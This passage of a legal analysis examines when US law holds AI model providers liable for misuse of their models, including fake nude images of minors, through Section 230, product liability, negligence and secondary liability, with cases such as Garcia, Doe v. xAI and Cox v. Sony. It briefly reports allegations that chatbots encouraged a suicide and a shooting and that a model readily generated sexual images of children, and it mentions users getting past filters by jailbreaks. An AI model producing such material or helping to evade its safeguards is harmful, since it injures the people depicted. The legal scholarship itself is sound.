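The maker of a customer-service bot might also claim immunity, arguing that the model provider created a libellous answer and the bot merely displayed it. Section 230 protects users of interactive computer services as well as their providers, so the argument has some basis in the text. It would be more convincing from a developer that passed on an unexpected answer than from one whose hidden instructions had steered the model towards it. If a court accepted both companies' arguments about the same sentence, the victim could sue only the end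 user, who may have done nothing but ask a question. The statute's words "in whole or in part" make that result unlikely.

A model provider's dealings with a developer can also weaken its defence. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the defendant sold a system for customising cars. Other firms wrote the software that ran on it, including "delete tunes" that switched off emission controls. The trial court held that EZ Lynk was immune because the software came from others, but the federal appeals court in New York disagreed. According to the government's complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with one maker of delete tunes about two years before launch, and the two firms jointly ran a Facebook group where drivers got help installing them. If true, this meant EZ Lynk had recruited the makers of unlawful software and was not a neutral intermediary.

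Goldman objects that every app store sets technical standards for developers and works with them to make their products run well. His point also applies to APIs, since model providers publish guides, answer support requests and promote successful customers. But the allegations against EZ Lynk were more specific, namely that it had courted developers whose products had an unlawful purpose. EZ Lynk would be a very good comparison for a model provider whose account manager helped a developer get a "nudify" feature working, but a poor one for a provider whose employees never looked at the developer's self-service account.

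### Proposals to exclude generative AI

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, with Senator Richard Blumenthal as co-sponsor. It would have removed the immunity from civil claims and criminal charges where the underlying conduct involved using or providing generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

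The bill would have covered API access, because selling that access is a way of providing generative AI. A victim would no longer have had to prove that the model contributed to what made the output unlawful. But the bill also reached well beyond generated content, so a social network that used a language model to sort or moderate its users' posts might have lost protection for those posts, the opposite of the result in *Ryan v. X Corp.* A narrower bill could keep the immunity for what users write and exclude only what a model adds. That would largely put the reasoning of *Bouck* into the statute, and judges would still have to separate the user's part from the model's.

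### The photo app

Suppose the classmate sues the model provider over the fake nude. The provider's API counts as an interactive computer service, and a claim that the provider made the picture and sent it to the app might well treat the provider as a publisher. The outcome would then depend on who created the unlawful part of the image.

The model provider's best argument is that others made the important choices. The pupil chose the victim and uploaded her face, and the app's maker wrote the instruction to undress her. The provider could add that the tool in *Bouck* invented sales talk that nobody had requested, while this model produced exactly what the maker asked for. It could also cite *Suddeth*, where Seeborg treated the scammers' decision to use the advisers' likenesses as the wrong.

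The classmate has the stronger argument. Her uploaded photograph showed her clothed and was presumably lawful. The finished picture is harmful because of the naked body, which the model generated on the provider's servers. In *Suddeth*, by contrast, Meta's software only distributed advertisements that the scammers had already made. The hidden instruction makes the app's maker responsible as well, but the provider still did more than carry the picture. A judge who followed *Bouck* would probably refuse to dismiss her claim, although a judge elsewhere could give more weight to the instruction.

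In a similar case, teenagers are suing xAI. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) allege that a man used xAI's technology, through an app on his phone, to make sexual images of them. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230.

If the pupil posted the picture on a social network, the network could still invoke Section 230 against many claims over hosting it, because the network had no part in making the image. The app's maker could not invoke it, because the maker wrote the instruction.

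If the classmate sued in a federal court in California and the judge rejected the immunity, the model provider would have to wait until the end of the case to appeal that ruling. In the meantime, her lawyers could demand whatever records the provider still had about the app.

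## When can a US victim sue the model provider for unsafe design or carelessness?

A victim who defeats a Section 230 defence must still prove a legal claim against the model provider. Most US suits over AI harm allege negligence, strict liability for a defective design, or both. State law governs both, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another. Judges developed these rules mostly for physical goods and physical injuries, but a model provider sells remote access to software, and the victim's injury may not be physical, as with a fake nude.

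### Defective design

In a strict liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility* test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the victim usually has to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Courts applying this second test come close to judging whether the maker made sensible choices, so a strict liability claim over design can resemble a claim for carelessness.

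California accepts either test. Under the second, once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Bystanders as well as buyers can generally sue, so the person in a fake picture doesn't need to have used the app that made it.

For an image model, the safer design might include a filter that checks each finished picture and blocks nudes of recognisable people. The model provider could reply that such a filter also blocks harmless pictures, such as medical illustrations, and a jury might have to weigh that drawback against the harm the filter would prevent.

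All this assumes that the model is a *product*. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and suppliers of services are normally liable only for negligence. API access looks somewhat like a service, because the developer pays for each use and never receives a copy of the model. But it also looks like a product, because every customer uses the same mass-produced model, which the provider designed in advance.

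Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms could be compared to either the book or the failed software.

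### Parts of someone else's product

The model provider did not design the downstream developer's app, so a victim may have to treat the model as a component. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating a sound component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

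A supplier is usually not liable for a buyer's dangerous product if it sold a component with many safe uses and did not design the product. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because it had sold a material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants.

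This comparison favors model providers. A foundation model also has many safe uses, and the maker of an abusive app may be unable to pay damages, as Vitek was. But DuPont could not watch how its customer used each piece of Teflon, whereas an API provider runs the model every time the app generates an image. The comparison also fails if the model is itself defective, for instance because it will produce a nude image of anyone in an uploaded photograph on request.

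### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia* is the main ruling so far on how these rules apply to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, the company's app, where users chat with invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case.

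Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than from the ideas or expressions it contained. Garcia had alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. This distinction helps victims who can point to a missing safeguard more than those who complain only about what a chatbot said.

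Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had not convinced her that words a language model strings together should count. Another defendant could still win on this question with better arguments or evidence.

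Character.AI's founders had developed a language model at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that Google's technology underlay Character.AI and that Google had substantially participated in integrating it. Google denied designing or managing the app or any of its components. Conway thought the allegations were enough to keep Google in the case as an alleged component supplier, and she also let a claim of knowing assistance continue.

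A model provider whose customer signed up online with a credit card could fairly say that it had nothing like this alleged involvement. That would be harder to argue if the provider's engineers had helped the developer adapt the model.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Ramakrishnan thinks extending product liability to AI models may be justified on balance, but that the case for it is weaker than many scholars and the first court to rule on it have supposed.

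### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the model is a product, because negligence applies to any activity that foreseeably puts others at risk. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It can also cover conduct that product liability may not, such as carelessly giving a dangerous customer access to a model that has no defect.

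Courts often judge a breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an output filter would cost a model provider $300,000 a year, including sales lost when it blocks harmless pictures. Without the filter, the provider expects 40 people a year to suffer harm worth $50,000 each. If the filter would protect 20 of them, it would prevent $1 million of harm, and leaving it out looks careless. If determined users could bypass the filter and it protected only five people, it would prevent $250,000 of harm, and the provider could defend leaving it out. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but lawyers on both sides will argue about these quantities.

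The duty requirement may be the greater obstacle in fake-image cases. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence law protects people from purely emotional or economic injury only in narrow circumstances. He gives the example of a careless company whose chatbot behaves sexually towards a child and causes severe distress. Unless the law develops, he says, the child would have no negligence claim against anyone, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

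He would fix this by borrowing from other areas of law. Courts would require model providers to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A victim could then argue that a model which makes a sexual picture of a real child has done something a person could go to prison for. But judges would have to change the law to adopt this rule, so a victim can't count on it today.

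Ramakrishnan also worries about the cost of proving a breach when the model provider holds the evidence. He would let a victim take her case to a jury by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, without expert evidence about how the provider trained or tested it. The jury could still find for the provider. A stronger version of the proposal would make the provider prove that it had taken care.

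This would work best where a chatbot does something nobody wanted, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. In a misuse case, the model may have done just what the developer asked, and the provider would deny that it had malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan would count behaviour closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime as a malfunction, so a victim could argue that generating a sexual picture of a real child qualifies. A court would still have to decide whether following the developer's instructions can be a malfunction.

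### Defences based on someone else's wrong

A model provider sued over misuse will argue that the developer or the end user is the real wrongdoer. US law generally imposes no duty to control other people or to protect strangers from them. Judges may rule out a duty on policy grounds even where a seller could foresee some misuse. Ramakrishnan quotes a legal restatement that gives the example of car dealers, who need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

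OpenAI is using a defence of this kind in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

The defence is weaker when the provider's own conduct created the danger. An API provider runs the model for each request, whereas a car dealer has no control over a car after the sale. A victim can therefore argue that she is suing over what the provider did, not over its failure to restrain a third party.

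The provider may also argue that the other person's wrong broke the chain of causation, so that the law should treat that person as the sole cause. A deliberate crime can break the chain, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse someone who left a bank vault open overnight. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over child sexual abuse material that he had allegedly made with Grok, and put the blame on him. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that xAI was at the same time being sued by plaintiffs who blamed the company.

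*Unforeseeable misuse* is a related defence. The maker of a screwdriver doesn't have to design it for use as a weapon. Model providers will struggle to argue that fake nudes were unforeseeable, because their own usage policies forbid them by name. The argument would be more convincing for an ingenious jailbreak that no tester had thought of.

Lastly, a provider may argue that the output is speech. *Garcia* left that question open, but the argument is unlikely to protect sexual images of real children. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, and several federal appeals courts have applied the same rule to innocent photographs of children altered to look sexual.

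### Strict liability for every misuse

Some scholars would go further and make AI companies pay for certain harms whether or not the model was defective or anyone was careless. US law already imposes this strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting with explosives. Among the scholars Ramakrishnan cites, Renee Henson defends strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would apply negligence to some harms and strict liability, product liability or no liability to others.

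Ramakrishnan argues that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would lead to results that almost no court would accept. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Each company enabled a crime, but it seems wrong to hold it liable just for releasing a useful tool.

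A model provider collects only part of the value its model creates, and the rest goes to users and to people who never pay for it. If the provider had to cover every loss from misuse, it might withhold features that do far more good than harm. In a negligence case, a court can consider those wider benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

The examples are persuasive against a rule that covers everything, but less so against a narrower one. The programming tutor teaches the thief a skill that has many honest uses and that he later applies himself, whereas an image model that digitally undresses a child produces the harmful image itself. A legislature could impose strict liability for that kind of output and leave the tutor alone. Negligence law may also give the child no remedy if her injury is purely emotional, as Ramakrishnan recognises.

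### *Doe v. xAI*

The real case closest to the photo-app example is a class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed against xAI in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026. Their lawyers, Annika Martin, Mark Chalos, Betsy Sugar and colleagues, set out the claims in a *Class Action Complaint* (2026). The claims described below are allegations, which xAI has yet to answer at a trial.

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the girls, Jane Doe 1, about sexual pictures of her. Someone she knew had made them from ordinary photographs, including what appeared to be her yearbook portrait, and put them on a Discord server that also held pictures of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month. According to an investigator, he had traded the files in Telegram groups for sexual material showing other children.

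Michigan Public (2026) reported that the man had not used the Grok chatbot or the social network X. Police told the mother of Jane Doe 2 that he had reached xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The lawyers allege that the app's unnamed maker had licensed or bought access to Grok. They describe the app as a "cut-out", an intermediary that let xAI profit from abusive images while shielding itself from liability. They also allege that xAI's servers must have produced the pictures, because xAI's customers use the model on those servers and do not receive a copy of it.

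The lawyers plead the licensing arrangement and the use of xAI's servers "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes these things but can't yet prove them. To show that xAI sells image generation to other apps, they cite its announcement of the Grok Imagine API on 28 January 2026, but that was about a month after the arrest. The app might have had earlier access by another route, but the complaint doesn't identify one.

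The alleged role of xAI's servers is central to the first three of the thirteen counts. These rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child pornography offences sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The lawyers argue that the uploaded photographs were lawful and became illegal only when Grok altered them. On this theory, xAI itself produced the images, possessed them on its servers and distributed them through the app. The fixed sum helps victims because distress is hard to value in money, and suing under the statute avoids negligence law's limits on claims for emotional injury.

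These offences require knowledge, however. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award under the same statute to two girls whose innocent pictures a lawyer had altered for use as court exhibits. The lawyer knew what he was making, but the Tennessee plaintiffs allege that xAI's leaders knew something more general, that a model able to make sexual images of adults would also make them of children. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge amounts to knowingly producing particular pictures that no employee may have seen.

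In another federal count, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of benefiting from a sex-trafficking venture. Their California counts include commercial use of the girls' likenesses and unfair competition, and they also sue for public nuisance and emotional distress.

For the design and negligence counts, the lawyers list precautions that they call standard in the industry:

- removing sexual material from training data
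- hiring outsiders to attack the model before release
- rejecting suspicious prompts
- checking finished images before the user sees them

They allege that xAI used none of the standard methods and instead advertised a "spicy" mode. They also quote published instructions for Grok not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant someone underage. They acknowledge another instruction not to create child sexual abuse material, but argue that such an instruction will inevitably fail and that a model can be safe for children only if it makes no sexual images of anyone. That part of the design claim will weaken if xAI can show that other techniques protect children well enough.

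The design counts also fit the Tennessee facts awkwardly. They describe Grok as a consumer product that people download from Apple's and Google's app stores and that reaches them without substantial change, but the man allegedly used another company's app. To win on these counts, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that the model inside that app was defective or that xAI took part in the harmful integration.

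Some of the most striking evidence about Grok is also too recent to help the plaintiffs much. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The man had made his pictures before his arrest in late December, so to prove that xAI should have foreseen them, the plaintiffs will need earlier evidence, such as xAI's advertising of the spicy mode that autumn.

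xAI can point to the policy of its social network. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement that X removes child sexual abuse material, acts against accounts that break its rules and reports people who seek such material to the police where necessary. But a policy for posts on X doesn't show what xAI did about pictures that it allegedly supplied to another company's app.

### The July 2026 amendment

On 14 July 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint, adding two victims from Wyoming and Wisconsin and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes a new allegation that the app on the Tennessee man's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Lieff Cabraser, the lead law firm, now describes one class of people whose images went through Grok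 and another whose images went through apps built on Stability AI's models.

Neither account makes clear whether the Tennessee plaintiffs still allege that the app also ran on Grok. Both new plaintiffs allege that men they knew used Grok directly. If the original app ran only on Stable Diffusion, the case will be much less useful for judging the liability of a company that sells access to its model through an API.

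The claims against Stability AI concern its decision to publish weights. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the allegation that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the training data included child sexual abuse material. The company is also alleged to have encouraged new "nudify" apps by weakening version 2.0's stronger protections after users complained. Stability AI told NPR that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong".

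If the plaintiffs can prove this sequence, they have unusually strong evidence that a safer design was possible, because the company had already built and released one. But Ramakrishnan warns that product liability may not cover many open releases, since it normally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. Negligence would then be the more reliable claim.

The amendment also strengthens the case against xAI over direct use of Grok. According to the complaint, the stepfather of Jane Doe 4 used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. He allegedly chose Grok because it was more willing than other models to follow his prompts. That could help prove causation, since it suggests that a stricter model would have refused him.

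xAI allegedly sent one report about him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The report included the original photograph but none of the generated images and no IP address. The plaintiffs argue that breaking the federal reporting law is negligence in itself. xAI may have a defence here, because the center wrote in March 2026 that many companies' reports lack useful detail precisely because the law does not require it. Failing to report a known offence at all would be harder to defend.

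By early December 2026, no ruling on whether to dismiss the case had been publicly reported. A separate class action, which began in January 2026, concerns images that people made directly with Grok. Watwe's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists claims for defective design, defective manufacture and negligence, among others. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that xAI wanted to move that suit to Texas under X's terms of service and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Three of the four plaintiffs use X, but the fourth allegedly learned of the images only after her father's arrest and is not said to have an account. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He did not decide whether xAI is liable.

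### The photo app

The classmate in the photo-app example would probably sue for both defective design and negligence. For the design claim, she would treat the image model as a component of the app. The small firm signed up online, so the model provider took no part in designing the app, and she would have to show that the model itself was defective.

Her claim would then depend largely on the provider's filters. If the provider didn't check finished images, she could point to competitors that did, and a court that regards software as a product would probably let her claim go ahead. If the provider ran a good filter and the app's hidden instruction bypassed it in an unusual way, she would find it much harder to name a safer design.

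Her negligence claim could include the provider's failure to check its customer. If the provider has 18,000 business customers, having an employee spend ten minutes on each one's website would take 3,000 hours and cost about $150,000 at $50 an hour. A large provider could afford this, and could save money by checking only customers who use the image model. The provider could hardly call the check impractical if the advertisement was on the app's website from the start, though a check might miss an advertisement that the app's maker added later.

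The provider's best reply to the negligence claim is that the classmate suffered no physical injury. Her lawyers would look for an exception in her state's law or bring one of the statutory claims in *Doe*. A claim under Masha's Law could bring her $150,000, but she would have to prove that the provider had the required knowledge. The picture would also have to meet the federal definition of child pornography, and nudity alone may not be enough. The pupil's wrongdoing would give the provider little protection, because the app existed to make such pictures and the provider's usage policy shows that it foresaw them.

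## When does knowing about misuse make the model provider an accomplice?

Negligence and design claims concern the model provider's own product and precautions. A victim can also argue that the provider is liable for helping the downstream developer or end user commit a wrong. This is called secondary liability. In injury cases, it usually takes the form of *aiding and abetting*, the civil counterpart of being an accomplice to a crime.

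Help alone does not make a company an accomplice. A landlord who rents an office to the maker of an abusive app, for example, does not become responsible for the app. Courts therefore ask what the helper knew and intended. Knowledge can be *general*, meaning awareness that some customers misbehave, or *specific* to a particular customer or act. *Intent* means wanting the wrong to succeed, but courts can sometimes infer it from near-certain knowledge. In 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone.

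### Social networks and gun makers

After a member of ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Turkey, his family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The suit relied on a federal statute that lets US nationals injured by international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives it substantial assistance. ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money. The family alleged that the companies knew this, removed too little ISIS content and promoted some of it through their algorithms.

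The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies had given ISIS no special help or encouragement, treating it like their billion-plus other users, and their services were only distantly connected to the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court disposed of *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Section 230 case, on the same ground.

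Mexico lost a similar argument in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their guns. To get around it, Mexico argued that seven American manufacturers had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some dealers made such sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any particular sale or dealer, and the manufacturers sold only to distributors, who supplied the dealers.

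Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had failed to police their dealers and had sold guns with Spanish names and designs alluding to Mexican history. Kagan replied that failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding it, and that those designs might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

A model provider can rely on both decisions if a victim shows only that some of its thousands of customers misuse the API. The decisions help the provider less if the victim can identify the developer responsible, because the provider deals directly with that developer and keeps running the model, whereas a gun maker has no further role after shipping the gun. The provider could answer that Twitter also kept running its own servers, yet the Court called its role passive. A court would have to decide whether generating harmful material is more like hosting a post or taking part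 in the wrong.

Kagan contrasted these cases with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute narcotics. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A model provider would be in a similar position if its sales staff offered a volume discount to a "nudify" app that its safety staff had already flagged.

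Some statutes don't let victims sue a helper, whatever it knew. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement, alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let China identify and arrest them. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the Supreme Court majority held that a statute allowing suits against torturers did not extend to those who aid them, because the statute did not mention aiding and abetting. It also refused to let judges create new claims for violations of international law. A victim of AI misuse therefore needs a statute that covers helpers, or must rely on state law. State judges have long recognised aiding and abetting, and may define it less strictly than the Supreme Court does.

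### *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright law has its own form of secondary liability, called *contributory infringement*. Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts but permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

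In March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways. It can show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did when it promoted its file-sharing software as a tool for piracy. Or it can show that the company sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Sony had benefited from that limit in 1984, when the Court refused to hold it liable for selling the Betamax video recorder because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later. Cox had neither encouraged piracy nor tailored its service to it, and knowing about piracy while doing too little to stop it was not enough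 to make Cox liable.

The ruling also undercut a Ninth Circuit test that would have suited API cases well. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the test made a computer system's operator liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. A model provider can often take such a measure by closing an account.

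Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would also have let copyright owners argue aiding and abetting. That argument failed here because Cox knew which connection someone had used to infringe but not who had used it. It might have been anyone in a household, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller internet company that bought its connection from Cox. Her approach would be riskier for a model provider that knew a developer had built its whole product for an unlawful purpose, because the developer holding the account would be the wrongdoer.

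A general-purpose API plainly has substantial lawful uses. *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) concludes that the provider of such a tool shouldn't be liable just because some users generate infringing material, though the provider's design choices, marketing and internal messages could still reveal intent. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* (Lyons, 2026) notes that Sony had no continuing relationship with Betamax buyers. *Cox* extends the same protection to services that could monitor their customers, as an API provider can. Lyons also notes that the ruling covers only contributory copyright claims, so it does not decide a case about fraud or a fake nude.

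*Cox* also left open vicarious infringement, which requires no knowledge. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious infringement because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Model providers usually charge by use and can block requests, so they may be more exposed than Cox was. A copyright owner would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers.

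### When the provider makes the copy

*Cox* protects a company from liability for other people's copying, but not for copies it made itself, because direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent. The copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

When an app's user asks for a picture of a film character, the model produces it on the provider's servers, and the two sides will disagree about who made the copy. The AI search company Perplexity has argued that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. A similar argument worked for a cable company in 2008, when the federal appeals court in New York held that customers using its remote video recorders made the copies themselves. Unlike a video recorder,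 which stores the programme the customer chose, a model adds details of its own.

In their suit against the Chinese company MiniMax, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that its video generator, Hailuo, often showed their characters with costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In May 2026 a federal court in California let the studios pursue claims of both direct and contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). A co-defendant, Nanonoble, had cited *Cox*, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) reports. But the defendants had allegedly advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters, and the court treated this as inducement. They also ran the consumer product themselves. The studios would have found it harder to blame the model provider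 if a separate developer had written those advertisements.

### Other rulings since *Cox*

A ruling against Nvidia shows that a company can't always defend one harmful tool by pointing to the lawful uses of everything else it sells. Authors alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia replied that its wider AI development platform had many lawful uses. In May 2026 the judge looked only at the scripts, which allegedly did nothing except speed up infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). On this reasoning, a court might judge a clothes-removal feature separately from the rest of a provider's API. The judge also held that a company can induce infringement without advertising it. He dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to amend, partly because the authors hadn't shown that Nvidia could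 stop customers from using the books.

Several plaintiffs have given up claims that rest on users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) listed the Advance Local newspaper group among them in July. In August Judge Stein permanently dismissed claims by The New York Times and the Daily News that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, which the newspapers had agreed to after *Cox*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that he also refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft. The image company Midjourney has also invoked *Cox*. Disney and other studios reply that the ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to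 Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

One early ruling outside AI gives more weight to complaints. A photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures, and a federal court in California let his company's claims proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the court distinguished the Cox decision because Cox had at least tried to discourage piracy. That distinction may not survive an appeal, since Thomas wrote that knowledge and insufficient action alone can't establish liability.

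### Statutes that require less than intent

Under federal law on child abuse images, a company can be liable if it knowingly produces, distributes or possesses the images, even if it did not want anyone else's crime to succeed. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. xAI* allege that xAI did this. Knowledge can be hard to prove, because the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a distributor must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor.

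Federal trafficking law requires less knowledge. A victim can sue a company that knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture if the company *should have known* that the venture involved trafficking. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago let a victim sue Salesforce, which had sold customised software and business advice to Backpage, a website where traffickers advertised. A model provider that tailored its service to a similar customer could face the same claim. But the law fits the photo app badly, because fabricating a nude picture needn't involve a commercial sex act or forced labour.

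### Three versions of the photo app

If nobody at the model provider has noticed the app, the classmate can't prove aiding and abetting. The provider knows that some customers misuse image models, but the gun makers knew as much about their dealers, and that was not enough. She would also struggle to prove that the provider knowingly produced or possessed her picture. She would do better to claim negligence and defective design, which do not require actual knowledge.

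The classmate's case is stronger if, say, twelve earlier victims had complained and the provider had traced the app to an account but kept selling to it. The provider could cite Kagan's doubt that merely selling to known rogue dealers could ever be aiding and abetting, and add that it gave this developer no discount or advice. The classmate would reply that Mexico couldn't name the dealers, whereas this provider knew from the complaints which customer it was, and that customer advertised its app for undressing people. Further fake nudes were almost certain if the provider kept running the model for the app, and under Sotomayor's reasoning a court could infer intent from that. The classmate seems to have the better argument, though *Smith & Wesson* makes the outcome uncertain.

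If the complaints showed that the app was undressing children, they would also support a claim under the child abuse image laws, but the provider could still dispute whether it knew about this particular picture. Many victims would not know whose model the app used, so their complaints might never reach the provider.

The classmate's case is strongest if the provider itself advertises the feature, for example by showing developers how well its API removes clothes from photographs. Such advertising would be the active encouragement that was missing in *Taamneh*, and a usage policy forbidding fake nudes would be a poor defence. An advertisement for "spicy" images of fictional adults would be weaker evidence, because the provider could compare it to the guns with Spanish names, which also appealed to lawful buyers.

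### Does the law reward not looking?

A provider that checks less traffic learns of less misuse, so a rule based on knowledge can favour providers that don't check. Sotomayor made a related objection to *Cox*, that it lets companies ignore even the misuse they know about. She imagined a customer who tells an internet company that a more scrupulous rival cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the company could sell him a connection without fear of liability. An AI developer banned by one provider could likewise open an account with another.

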